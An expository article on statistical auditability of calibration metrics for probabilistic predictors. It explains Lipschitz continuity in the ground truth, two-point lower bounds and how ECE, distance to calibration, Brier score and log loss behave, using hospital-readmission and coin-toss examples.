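# Lipschitz continuity in the ground truth as a requirement for auditable error metrics

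## What does it mean for an error metric to be Lipschitz in the ground truth?

An error metric grades a probabilistic predictor with a single number. The predictor might give the chance of rain tomorrow, or the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. The grade depends on both the predictor and the world, since the same rain forecasts can be excellent in one climate and poor in another. A metric is Lipschitz in the ground truth if a small change in the world can change the grade only by a proportionately small amount. The property is named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who studied functions whose rate of change is bounded. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (September 2025), Derhake, Devic and colleagues made it a requirement for error metrics. They argued that without it, there may be no finite amount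 of data that is enough to measure a metric reliably.

### The auditor's position

Suppose a hospital asks an auditor to check a fixed model that predicts readmission. The auditor can run the model on any patient record and has a sample of past patients, labelled 1 if they were readmitted and 0 if they were not. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, also lets the auditor query the predictor at any input and draw labelled examples from the true distribution. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hospital has only two kinds of patient.

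| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's prediction | True probability of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Older | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The *predictor*, written f, gives each input a probability that its label is 1. Here f is 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6 for older ones. The *ground truth*, written p*, is the true probability that the label is 1 at each input, which is 0.2 for younger patients and 0.8 for older ones. The *marginal* is the distribution of the inputs, half younger and half older. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the marginal and the ground truth together determine the true distribution, D, of inputs and labels. For instance, the chance that a random patient is both older and readmitted (label 1) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

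The ground truth is the awkward one of these objects because, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we never see its values, only the labels. An older patient either comes back or doesn't, and no record contains the true probability, 0.8. With only two kinds of patient, the auditor could estimate that probability by averaging the labels of many older patients. But real records rarely repeat, so the auditor usually has only one label per input and can't average.

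Błasiok and colleagues treat a calibration measure as a function of two arguments, the true distribution and the predictor. With the marginal held fixed, the measure can be written as M(f, p*). The auditor knows the predictor f exactly but knows p* only through a sample, so the audit is affected by how much M changes when p* shifts slightly.

We need a distance to make "slightly" precise. The *ℓ1 distance* between two predictors, or between two ground truths, is their average absolute difference over the marginal. If the true rate among older patients were 0.7 instead of 0.8, with younger patients unchanged, the ℓ1 distance between the new ground truth and the old one would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. The two versions of the hospital differ most on the event "an older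 patient who returns", which has probability 0.40 in the original and 0.35 in the new version, so the TV distance is also 0.05.

The ℓ1 distance and the TV distance are always equal when the distributions have the same marginal over inputs. At each input, one label gains the probability that the other loses, and the event that best distinguishes the distributions pairs every input with the label that gained. In an example from Derhake and colleagues with three equally likely inputs, raising the true probability at one input by α gives a TV distance of α/3. The equality is useful because the Lipschitz requirement uses the ℓ1 distance, while the TV distance limits how well a sample can distinguish the two distributions.

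A predictor is *perfectly calibrated* if, for each prediction v it makes, a fraction v of the inputs given that prediction have label 1. The hospital's model is not perfectly calibrated, since it gives 0.6 to older patients and 80% of them return. A model that predicted 0.5 for everybody would be, because half of all patients return. The *distance to calibration* (dCE), which Błasiok and colleagues introduced, is the ℓ1 distance from f to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. Qiao notes that every calibrated predictor on a finite set of inputs comes from dividing the inputs into groups and predicting each group's true average. Here we can either separate the two kinds of patient, which gives the ground truth, or combine them, which gives the constant 0.5. The ground truth is at distance 0.25 from the model and the constant is at distance 0.05, so dCE is 0.05.

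Finally, a metric is *auditable* if an auditor can measure it to any chosen accuracy, with high probability, from a number of samples fixed in advance, whatever the true distribution in the class under consideration. The number must be fixed in advance because an auditor can't plan an audit if the amount of data needed depends on the answer. For example, the overall readmission rate is auditable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, 738 random patients are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether the true rate is 2% or 50%.

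### The requirement

A metric M is L-Lipschitz in the ground truth if, for every predictor f, every marginal and every two ground truths p1 and p2,

|M(f, p1) − M(f, p2)| ≤ L · ℓ1(p1, p2).

The two terms on the left are the errors of the same predictor f under two possible ground truths, and the constant L limits how far apart those errors can be for a given distance between the ground truths.

Distance to calibration satisfies this condition with L = 1, as Derhake and colleagues prove, and the bound is tight in the hospital example. If the true rate among older patients falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the overall rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the nearest calibrated predictor becomes the constant 0.45. This predictor differs from the model by 0.05 on younger patients and 0.15 on older ones, an average of 0.10. The metric therefore rises by 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10, when the ground truth changes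 by an average of 0.05.

Holding the marginal fixed isolates the part of the world that the auditor sees least directly. Qiao proves that dCE changes by at most five times the TV distance between two distributions, even when their marginals also differ. The constant is larger because the result covers more kinds of change. Qiao's purpose is partly computational, since the bound lets an algorithm compute dCE on a simpler distribution near the original, with a known limit on the error.

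The size of L matters as well as its existence. Suppose M runs from 0 to 1 and the auditor has learned p* to within 0.01 in ℓ1 distance. If L = 1, the auditor knows M to within 0.01, but if L = 1,000, the bound is 10, which is wider than M's whole range and therefore useless. Derhake and colleagues count both a very large constant and the lack of any constant as violations, since either way an auditor might have to approximate p* extremely closely.

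Taken literally, the requirement is somewhat stronger than an auditor needs. The square root of the gap between the average prediction and the overall rate of label 1 is not Lipschitz. When the gap grows from 0 to 0.0001, the root grows from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as much. For a gap of 0.000001 the ratio is a thousand, so no constant L works. But an auditor can easily estimate the gap, and knowing it to within 0.0025 gives its root to within 0.05. Measurement fails when the metric jumps. A Lipschitz bound rules out jumps and also quantifies the metric's sensitivity, which is a good reason to prefer it. Derhake and colleagues use "continuous" in one statement of their condition and "Lipschitz" in another.

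### Two familiar scores

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. At an input with prediction f and true probability p*, the label is 1 with probability p* and costs (1 − f)², and otherwise it is 0 and costs f². The expected cost is therefore

p*(1 − f)² + (1 − p*)f² = f² + p*(1 − 2f).

With f fixed, the expected Brier score is a straight line in p*. Its slope, 1 − 2f, lies between −1 and 1, so the score is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. For the hospital's model, the score is 0.225 when older patients return at rate 0.8 and 0.235 when they return at rate 0.7. The ground truth moved by 0.05 and the score by 0.01, one fifth as much, matching the slope's size at f = 0.6. Auditing the score is no harder than auditing the readmission rate, because each squared difference lies between 0 and 1 and the same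 738 patients therefore give the average to within 0.05.

The expected squared loss is linear in p*, but it is the sum of two quadratic parts whose squared terms cancel. Gopalan and Hu identify these parts as the average of (f − p*)², which measures the predictor's distance from the truth, and the average of p*(1 − p*), which measures the randomness of the labels. An auditor who measures only the sum cannot tell whether a poor score comes from a bad model or from unpredictable labels. For the same reason, Błasiok and colleagues do not accept the Brier score as a calibration measure. It lacks *completeness*, the property that a predictor meeting the stated ideal exactly gets error zero. Someone who predicts 0.5 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. A metric that is Lipschitz in the ground truth is stable, but it may not measure what the auditor wants to know.

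Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred. Its expected value at an input is −p* log f − (1 − p*) log(1 − f). This is also linear in p*, but its slope has absolute value |log(f/(1 − f))|. With natural logarithms, that is 0 at f = 0.5, about 4.60 at f = 0.99 and about 9.21 at f = 0.9999. It grows without bound as f approaches 0 or 1, so no single L bounds the slope for every predictor.

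Suppose a model predicts 0.9999 for everyone. If the label is always 1, its expected log loss is about 0.0001. If one case in a thousand has label 0, the expected loss is about 0.0093, roughly ninety times higher, and nearly all of it comes from those rare cases. More than a third of samples of a thousand would contain no such cases. At f = 1 exactly, the loss is discontinuous in p*, since it is zero if p* = 1 and infinite for any smaller value.

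This problem is easy to fix by clipping a model's predictions to between 0.01 and 0.99 before scoring them. The slope of the expected log loss grows only logarithmically as predictions approach 0 or 1, so within this range the expected loss is 4.6-Lipschitz in the ground truth. However, the score then measures the clipped model and no longer penalizes the original for predicting with certainty.

### Continuity in the predictor, and fairness between people

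Much of the literature on calibration requires a different kind of stability. A metric is *continuous in the predictor* if, with the true distribution fixed, a small change in f makes a small change in the metric. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example of how this can fail. A forecaster announces a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The standard calibration score, a finite-record form of expected calibration error, evaluates the two forecasts separately and is about 0.33. If the forecaster had said 30% every time, the score would have been 0, because it rained on 90 of the 300 days.

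Foster and Hart call this score highly discontinuous in the forecasts and outcomes together, but the jumps come from changes in the forecasts. If the forecasts stay fixed and it rains on one more day, the score changes by at most 1/300. Distance to multicalibration, which extends dCE to many overlapping groups of people, changes little under small changes in f but can jump under small changes in p*. Distance to calibration changes little in both cases, since Błasiok and colleagues show that it is also 1-Lipschitz in the predictor.

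In the fairness literature, "Lipschitz" describes a different requirement, that a classifier treat similar people similarly (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011, *Fairness Through Awareness*). *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) writes the condition as d_Y(f(x1), f(x2)) ≤ L · d_X(x1, x2), where d_X measures how different two people are and d_Y how different their outcomes are, and calls a model individually fair when L is at most 1. This condition compares two people under one model and does not involve p*, while the requirement on metrics compares two possible values of the ground truth p*. A model could give very different predictions to two nearly identical patients, and its expected Brier score would still be 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth.

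### Where the requirement came from

Continuity entered the subject through work on forecasting. Results from 1985 by David Oakes and Philip Dawid show that no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated if an adversary can choose the outcomes. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008, first presented in 2004) avoids this result by using a weaker test. The usual test counts a forecast in full if it falls within a small window and ignores it just outside. The paper replaces the window with Lipschitz functions of the forecast, whose weight decreases gradually, and proves that a deterministic rule can pass every such test. It applies the result to game theory, where players respond to public forecasts of one another's moves, and does not consider auditing.

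Błasiok and colleagues applied these ideas to measurement. They proposed distance to calibration as the standard for judging other calibration measures, and they criticized expected calibration error for jumping when the predictor barely changes. This is still stability in f. Gopalan and Hu's survey has the same emphasis. It lists four desirable properties for a notion of approximate calibration, including robustness when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, but none mentions a change in the ground truth. The list does include efficient measurement, which implicitly involves the ground truth.

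When Derhake and colleagues tried to extend distance to calibration to several groups at once, they found that the resulting metric, distance to multicalibration, can be discontinuous in the ground truth, and therefore not Lipschitz. In their example, which has three inputs and two groups, a predictor's distance to multicalibration is 0 under one ground truth and above 0.3 under others arbitrarily close to it.

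## Why can no finite sample measure an error that jumps?

In the three-input example from Derhake and colleagues, the same predictor can have very different errors in two almost identical worlds. If the worlds are close enough, a thousand labelled records from one look just like a thousand from the other, so the auditor cannot tell which error is correct. A larger sample would distinguish those two worlds, but there is always a closer pair that the larger sample cannot distinguish. Statisticians call the general form of this argument Le Cam's two-point method and use it to prove that a quantity is hard to estimate.

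### The two-point argument

Suppose an auditor can estimate a metric M from m labelled records so that, for any true distribution, the estimate is within ε of M's value with probability at least 1 − δ. Let D0 and D1 be two distributions whose values of M differ by more than 2ε. An estimate within ε of one value is then more than ε from the other.

Let A be the event that the estimate lands within ε of M(D0). If the records come from D0, A has probability at least 1 − δ. If they come from D1, A happens only when the procedure fails, so its probability is at most δ. Write S0 and S1 for the distributions of a whole sample of m records from D0 and from D1. The sample alone determines whether A happens, and the two probabilities of A differ by at least 1 − 2δ, so

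TV(S0, S1) ≥ 1 − 2δ.

At 5% error the right-hand side is 0.9. Any accurate estimator is therefore also a reliable test of which distribution produced the data.

But samples from similar distributions are themselves similar. If TV(D0, D1) = t, it is possible to draw one record from each distribution in a linked way, so that the two records are identical with probability 1 − t. After m such draws, all m pairs match with probability (1 − t)ᵐ, which is at least 1 − mt. When they all match, the two samples are the same. The distance between S0 and S1 is therefore at most mt, and the two bounds together give

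m ≥ (1 − 2δ) / TV(D0, D1).

If M takes values more than 2ε apart on distributions that are arbitrarily close together, the right-hand side grows without limit, so no finite sample size m is large enough.

Derhake and colleagues apply this argument to their example and let the auditor query the predictor any number of times. The queries don't help because the predictor is the same in both worlds. More computing power doesn't help either, since the argument covers every procedure that works from the sample.

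### A coin that may be fair

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every patient, and every patient has the same true probability p of returning to hospital. The labels are then tosses of a coin with bias p. Let the metric be 0 if p is exactly 0.5, meaning the model is perfectly calibrated, and 1 otherwise.

An auditor who wants the right answer 95% of the time must at least be able to tell p = 0.5 from p = 0.51. For a single toss the total variation distance is 0.01, so the inequality above demands 90 tosses. This is correct but far too low, because mt overstates how fast the evidence from independent tosses builds up. A better bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are under one distribution than under the other. It simply adds up over independent tosses. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, lists the Bretagnolle–Huber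 inequality, which converts the divergence into a limit on total variation:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

For the left side to reach 0.9, the total divergence must be at least ln(1/0.19), or about 1.66. One toss contributes about 0.0002 when the alternatives are 0.5 and 0.51, so the auditor needs at least about 8,300 tosses. For 0.5 and 0.501, one toss contributes a hundredth as much, so the minimum is about 830,000 tosses.

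These are lower bounds. The best test compares the share of heads with a cut-off halfway between the two biases. By the normal approximation, it needs about 27,000 tosses in the easier case and 2.7 million in the harder one. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) describes as well known that the number of tosses must grow as the inverse square of the bias. For any two distributions, *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives a required sample size proportional to 1/H², with only a logarithmic factor for extra confidence. H is the *Hellinger distance*, and H² is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of their two probabilities. For coins with biases 0.5 and 0.5 + η, H² is close to η².

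No fixed number of tosses is enough for the certificate, because some biased coin is always too close to fair. A procedure that passes a fair coin 95% of the time also passes a very slightly biased one almost 95% of the time, and each of those passes is wrong. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, states that the average error for at least one of the two distributions must be at least half the gap between their metric values, multiplied by 1 − TV. As the coins approach each other, this bound tends to 1/2, which an auditor can match by answering "1/2" without tossing the coin.

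The auditor can still conclude that a coin is biased whenever the share of heads is far enough from one half, and can keep false alarms below 5%. But no sample can show that the coin is exactly fair. Similarly, the error in the three-input example drops to 0 at a single ground truth, so an auditor could sometimes prove that the predictor is flawed but could never certify that it is not.

### How much continuity does auditing require?

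The two-point inequality also limits how much an auditable metric can change between nearby distributions. If, for every ε, m(ε) samples are enough to measure the metric to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, then any two distributions closer than (1 − 2δ)/m(ε) in total variation must have metric values at most 2ε apart. For example, if 1,000 records are enough to measure a metric to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, then two distributions less than 0.0009 apart cannot differ by more than 0.1 in the metric.

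This property is *uniform continuity*, which means that for each tolerance, a single distance keeps changes in the metric within that tolerance everywhere. When the two distributions share a marginal, their total variation distance equals the ℓ1 distance between their ground truths, so every auditable metric is uniformly continuous in p*. This holds even if the auditor knows the marginal exactly.

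A cheaper audit requires a smoother metric. If C/εᵃ samples are enough for every ε, solving the inequality for ε gives

|M(D0) − M(D1)| ≤ 2 · (C · t / (1 − 2δ))^(1/a),

where t is again the total variation distance. This is a *Hölder condition* with exponent 1/a, which limits the change in the metric to a constant times a power of the distance. The Lipschitz condition is the case with exponent 1. To force it by this route, we would need an audit that costs only 1/ε, and even the bias of a coin costs 1/ε². From a cost of 1/ε² the argument yields exponent 1/2, so the metric may still change as fast as the square root of the distance.

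Root mean squared error, the square root of the Brier score, is not Lipschitz in the ground truth but is easy to audit. If a model predicts 0 for everyone, its Brier score is the overall rate p and its root mean squared error is √p, whose slope grows without bound as p approaches 0. The square root of the gap between the average prediction and the overall rate is also easy to audit without being Lipschitz. The squared differences in the Brier score lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most their mean. The estimate of root mean squared error therefore has a typical error of at most 1/√m for every predictor and every true distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, 8,000 records are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

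The table compares four metrics of a coin with bias p. The sample sizes come from simple bounds and are sufficient for accuracy 0.05 at 95% confidence, though not always necessary.

| Metric | Continuity in total variation | Sufficient tosses | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from fair, \|p − 0.5\| | Lipschitz | 738 | 1/ε² |
| √p | Hölder, exponent 1/2 | 8,000 | 1/ε² |
| √\|p − 0.5\| | Hölder, exponent 1/2 | about 295,000 | 1/ε⁴ |
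| 0 if p = 0.5, otherwise 1 | Jumps | No number | None |

The two square roots have the same exponent but require different numbers of tosses. Evidence accumulates faster near p = 0, where a single head rules out p = 0, than near p = 0.5, where no single toss rules out any nearby value. Hellinger distance reflects this difference and total variation does not. Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, recall the standard inequalities H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H. A metric that is Lipschitz in total variation is therefore Lipschitz in Hellinger distance too, but the reverse can fail, as it does for √p. If an audit needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples, the metric must be Lipschitz in Hellinger distance but not necessarily in total variation.

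Derhake and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition "a necessary condition" for auditing from samples. Read literally, this is too strong, because root mean squared error can be audited without meeting the condition, and uniform continuity is enough to rule out jumps.

A Lipschitz condition is still more useful than uniform continuity alone, which can allow metrics that need impractically large samples. For example, the metric 1/ln(1/|p − 0.5|), set to 0 at p = 0.5, is uniformly continuous and therefore auditable. But measuring it to an accuracy of 0.05 requires distinguishing a fair coin from one whose probability of heads differs from 0.5 by about 0.000045, which takes at least 400 million tosses. An accuracy of 0.025 takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses. Requiring a Lipschitz constant excludes metrics like this one and gives the auditor a number for planning the sample size.

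### From continuity back to a sample size

Continuity is also enough when the set of inputs, X, is finite. The auditor can use the *plug-in estimate*, which means computing the metric as if the sample were the whole population, with each pair of input and label given a probability equal to its share of the sample. There are 2|X| pairs, so for a sample of size m, the expected total variation distance between this empirical distribution and the true one is at most ½√(2|X|/m). If M is L-Lipschitz in total variation, the estimate is wrong by at most L times the distance. A sample of order |X|L²/ε² therefore brings the expected error below ε.

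For L = 1, accuracy 0.05 and 95% confidence, a standard version of this bound gives about 2,000 records for two kinds of patient, about 222,000 for a thousand kinds, and about 200 million for a million kinds. Qiao uses the plug-in estimate as the baseline for distance to calibration, which has L = 5 and would multiply these figures by 25.

The same method works for any uniformly continuous metric, since the auditor can learn the distribution closely enough to determine the metric to within ε. So on a finite set of inputs, uniform continuity in the whole distribution is necessary and sufficient for auditing. Valiant (2008), in *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions*, points out that ordinary continuity is enough here, because the distributions on a finite set form a compact space and every continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous.

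The factor |X| is sometimes an artefact of the method. The same 738 records are enough to measure the Brier score, however many kinds of patient exist. For other quantities, the number of samples needed does grow with the number of possible outcomes. The statistical distance between two unknown distributions on n outcomes is Lipschitz, since it changes by no more than the distributions themselves do. Yet Valiant proved that distinguishing a small distance from a large one takes nearly n samples.

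This result may not cover a metric that is Lipschitz only in p*, because the marginal is also unknown. Suppose a regulator measures the gap between the average prediction and the true rate in one group of patients, but counts the gap as 0 if the group makes up less than 10% of the population. With the marginal fixed, this metric is 10-Lipschitz in the ground truth. But the metric can drop from a large value to 0 as soon as the group's share falls below 10%, and no fixed sample size is enough to distinguish 10% from every share below it. Unlabelled records are often plentiful, but even a billion of them leave the exact share unknown. An auditor needs the metric to be continuous in the marginal too.

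If the set of inputs is infinite, learning the whole ground truth may be impossible. Kazakeviciute, Kazakevicius and Olivo (2017), in *Conditions for Existence of Uniformly Consistent Classifiers*, proved that an estimate of p* can converge uniformly over a class of possible ground truths only if the class is *totally bounded*, meaning that for any radius, finitely many ℓ1 balls of that radius cover the class. The class of all functions from an interval to [0, 1] is not totally bounded under the uniform marginal. Metrics that need only averages, such as the Brier score, remain auditable, but the plug-in argument no longer gives a guarantee for every Lipschitz metric.

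### Convergence without a guarantee

An estimator can converge to the right answer for every distribution and still offer no guarantee at any sample size. For the coin certificate, one such estimator answers 0 after m tosses if the share of heads is within 1/∛m of one half, and 1 otherwise. Random error in the share shrinks like 1/√m, faster than the threshold, so the answer for a fair coin eventually settles at 0. For a biased coin, the threshold eventually falls below the bias, and the answer settles at 1.

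After a million tosses the threshold is 0.01, so the rule almost always passes a coin with bias 0.501. The rule needs about a billion tosses to classify that coin correctly, and about a trillion for a coin with bias 0.5001. Although a large enough sample size exists for each coin, no single size works for all of them. The auditor can't choose the right size in advance because it depends on the bias that the audit is meant to find.

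Statisticians call the weaker property *pointwise consistency*, and many functions that jump have estimators with this property. *A note on the characterization of consistently estimable functions* (Jilovec, 1973) recounts Lucien Le Cam and Lorraine Schwartz's proof that a bounded function has a consistent estimator exactly when it is a limit of uniformly continuous functions. The coin certificate is such a limit. The function min(1, k|p − 0.5|) is k-Lipschitz, and as k grows it tends to 0 at p = 0.5 and to 1 everywhere else. The limit is not Lipschitz for any k, and the sample size an auditor needs grows with k. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) warn that similar definitions of testability have led to seemingly contradictory results, since a property may be testable under one definition but not another. A proof that an estimator of an error metric is consistent is therefore of little use to an auditor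 unless the convergence is uniform.

Student's t-test, perhaps the best-known test in statistics, has this weakness. It checks whether the mean of a distribution is zero, and for each fixed distribution with finite variance, its rate of false alarms approaches the intended 5% as the sample grows. But suppose a quantity equals 0.0001 almost always and −0.9999 once in ten thousand draws, so that its mean is exactly zero. About 90% of samples of a thousand miss the rare value, and in those samples every observation is the same small positive number. The test result then looks like overwhelming evidence that the mean is positive. A rarer exception has the same effect on a larger sample.

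Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no test avoids this problem. If the class of distributions is rich enough, any test of a zero mean with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any other mean. The cause is again a jump. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous value to any distribution can move its mean as far as we like, yet 99.9% of samples of a thousand won't contain that value. Quantities between 0 and 1, such as the squared differences in a Brier score, don't have this problem because a rare value can't be enormous. Log loss is unbounded unless the auditor clips the predictions.

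### The modulus of continuity

The *modulus of continuity* of a quantity at distance t is the most it can differ between two distributions no more than t apart. If a metric jumps, its modulus stays large however small t becomes. Donoho and Liu (1991), in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II*, used the modulus under Hellinger distance to quantify the link between continuity and sample size. They showed that for a quantity linear in the distribution, over a convex class, the best achievable worst-case error from n samples equals the modulus at 1/√n, up to constants. In these cases, estimating the quantity over the whole class is about as hard as estimating it over the hardest pair of distributions.

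The constants in this result may depend on the problem, so it is less useful when, for example, the number of inputs grows with the sample size. Polyanskiy and Wu removed that dependence under somewhat different technical conditions. They used a related distance, the χ²-divergence, to determine the best worst-case mean squared error to within a factor of about seven. They also showed that a simple estimator, which applies one well-chosen function to each record and averages the results, achieves it.

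The expected Brier score of a fixed predictor is linear in the distribution, so this theory fits it well. Distance to calibration is not linear, because the set of calibrated predictors changes with the ground truth. For nonlinear quantities, a two-point argument can badly understate the difficulty. Han's example is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a draw from k possible outcomes is. The best mean squared error has two parts, one of order (log k)²/n and one of order (k/(n log n))², and Han's two-point constructions recover only the first. With a million outcomes and 100,000 samples, the second part is about 400 times larger than the first, ignoring constants. A two-point argument can prove that an audit is impossible, but when it gives a finite sample size, the audit may need many more samples.

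In computer science, Valiant used a form of continuity that tolerates small jumps. A property is *weakly continuous* at a given tolerance if any two distributions within some fixed positive distance of each other have values that differ by no more than that tolerance. An auditor who wants accuracy only to 0.05 can accept a jump of 0.01. The entropies of two distributions on n outcomes differ by at most one bit if the distributions are within 1/(2 log n) of each other, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For about a million outcomes, that distance is 1/40.

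Valiant remarks that a "drastically discontinuous" property is not testable at all, but also gives an example of a jump that does not prevent testing. The quantity in the example equals −1 when two distributions are identical and equals their distance otherwise, so it jumps as soon as they differ. A tester can still separate identical pairs from pairs more than 1/2 apart, with a sample of order n^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, because the task excludes the pairs in between. Similarly, 738 tosses are enough to measure the coin certificate if the auditor knows beforehand that the bias is either exactly 0.5 or at least 0.1 away from it. That knowledge has to come from outside the sample, and an auditor of a hospital's model would rarely have grounds to assume that the true readmission rates avoid a narrow band around the jump.

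## Do the standard calibration errors meet the requirement?

Most of the usual calibration errors are Lipschitz in the ground truth, including expected calibration error, which theorists criticize most. Maximum calibration error is the exception. But a metric can meet this requirement and still be impossible to audit, and several of these metrics jump when the predictor changes slightly, so we have to check how each one responds to changes in both the ground truth and the predictor. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, identified 82 major calibration metrics and estimated that researchers propose about ten more each year.

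### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a predicted probability and the true frequency among inputs given that prediction. If f makes finitely many different predictions v,

ECE(f, p*) = Σᵥ |E[(p*(x) − v) · 1(f(x) = v)]|,

where 1(f(x) = v) equals 1 for inputs given the prediction v and 0 for all others. The hospital's model is 0.3 too high for younger patients and 0.2 too low for older ones, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

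Błasiok and colleagues use two inputs to show that an arbitrarily small change in the predictor can raise ECE from 0 to almost 1/2. The inputs a and b are equally likely, a always has label 0, and b always has label 1. A predictor that gives 1/2 to both is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the prediction for a drops to 1/2 − ε and the prediction for b rises to 1/2 + ε, the inputs no longer share a prediction. Each prediction then differs from its label by 1/2 − ε, so ECE is 1/2 − ε.

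Nothing like this happens if we hold the predictor fixed and move the ground truth from p1 to p2. The predictor alone determines which inputs belong to each term of the sum, so only the frequencies inside the terms change. By the triangle inequality,

|ECE(f, p1) − ECE(f, p2)| ≤ Σᵥ |E[(p1(x) − p2(x)) · 1(f(x) = v)]| ≤ ℓ1(p1, p2).

ECE is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. In the hospital example, it changes by the most this bound allows. When the true rate among older patients falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the ground truth moves by 0.05 and ECE falls by 0.05, to 0.20. Distance to calibration rises in the same case because the model, though now closer to the truth for older patients, is further from the nearest calibrated predictor.

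We can also let the marginal change. Gopalan and Hu write ECE as a maximum,

ECE = max over b of E[b(f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

where b is any function from predictions to values between −1 and 1. The best choice of b is 1 at predictions that are too low and −1 at predictions that are too high. For any single b, the quantity inside the expectation lies between −1 and 1, so its average differs by at most 2 · TV(D1, D2) between two distributions D1 and D2. The maximum over b can't change by more than that either. So ECE is 2-Lipschitz in total variation distance.

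This argument only requires b to be bounded, so it also works if we allow fewer functions b. Gopalan and Hu call the resulting metrics *weighted calibration errors*. Each is 2-Lipschitz in total variation and, with the marginal fixed, 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. The choice of functions affects continuity in the predictor and the number of samples an audit needs.

The jump in the two-point example is consistent with the bound of 2. The constant predictor produces the prediction-label pairs (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), while the adjusted one produces (1/2 − ε, 0) and (1/2 + ε, 1). The two distributions have no pair in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and a change of any size satisfies the bound.

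ECE is continuous in total variation but discontinuous in *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies earth mover's distance to prediction-label pairs, where the distance between two pairs is the difference between their predictions plus the difference between their labels. In the two-point example, every pair moves by ε, so the earth mover's distance is ε, but ECE changes by 1/2 − ε.

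The difference matters to an auditor whose model's predictions vary continuously. A sample contains finitely many predictions, and a continuous distribution gives those exact values probability zero. The total variation distance between the sample and the true distribution of pairs is therefore 1 at every sample size. The earth mover's distance between them shrinks at a rate of about 1/√m, where m is the number of records.

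### When few inputs share a prediction

On a finite set of inputs, the Lipschitz bound makes ECE auditable by the plug-in method. Auditing gets harder as the number of distinct predictions grows. Lane gives the example of ten data points with a predicted probability of 0.7, seven of which have label 1. Together they show perfect calibration, but a single such point shows an error of 0.3 if its label is 1 and 0.7 if its label is 0. If every prediction in the sample is unique, the plug-in estimate treats each record separately, and a perfectly calibrated model with predictions near 0.7 gets an ECE of about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

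A better estimator would not solve the problem. Suppose there are a million equally likely patients and the model gives each a slightly different prediction, all close to 0.7. If every prediction equals the patient's true probability, ECE is 0. If instead the true probability is 1 for about 70% of patients, scattered at random, and 0 for the rest, ECE is about 0.42. Unless a patient appears twice in the sample, the labels in both cases look like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads about 70% of the time. More than 95% of samples of 300 contain no repeated patient. Gopalan and Hu note that the sample size needed can grow as the square root of the number of inputs, so no fixed sample size is enough when the number of inputs is unlimited.

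The two ground truths are about 0.42 apart in ℓ1 distance, and the two ECE values also differ by about 0.42, which the Lipschitz bound allows, so ECE doesn't jump here. The auditor fails because it can learn almost nothing from a sample without repeats about which ground truth produced it. Being Lipschitz in the ground truth is useful only if the auditor can learn enough about the ground truth.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved a related result about training. Suppose a procedure takes n records and returns a predictor whose ECE is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true distribution. Then, for every distribution, at most n² different values account for all but a share γ of the predictor's outputs, with probability at least

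1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ².

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and σ² measures how random the labels are. σ² is the probability-weighted sum of the label's variance at each input in a set, minimized over all sets of inputs with total probability at least γ. If the inputs are continuous, every label is a fair coin toss and γ is 1/2, then σ² is 0.125. With 1,000 records and c = δ = 0.001, by the theorem, there is at least an 87% probability that at least half of the outputs fall on at most a million values.

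Even with a million values allowed, the theorem rules out a guarantee for any method whose outputs vary continuously. Such methods include logistic regression on a continuous input and *Platt scaling*, which recalibrates a model by fitting a logistic curve to its outputs. A procedure that ignores the inputs and predicts the overall rate for everybody can have the guarantee, since it only ever predicts one value. The n² comes from how often predictions repeat in a sample. If a model spreads its predictions evenly over more than n² values, a sample of n contains, on average, less than half a pair of equal predictions.

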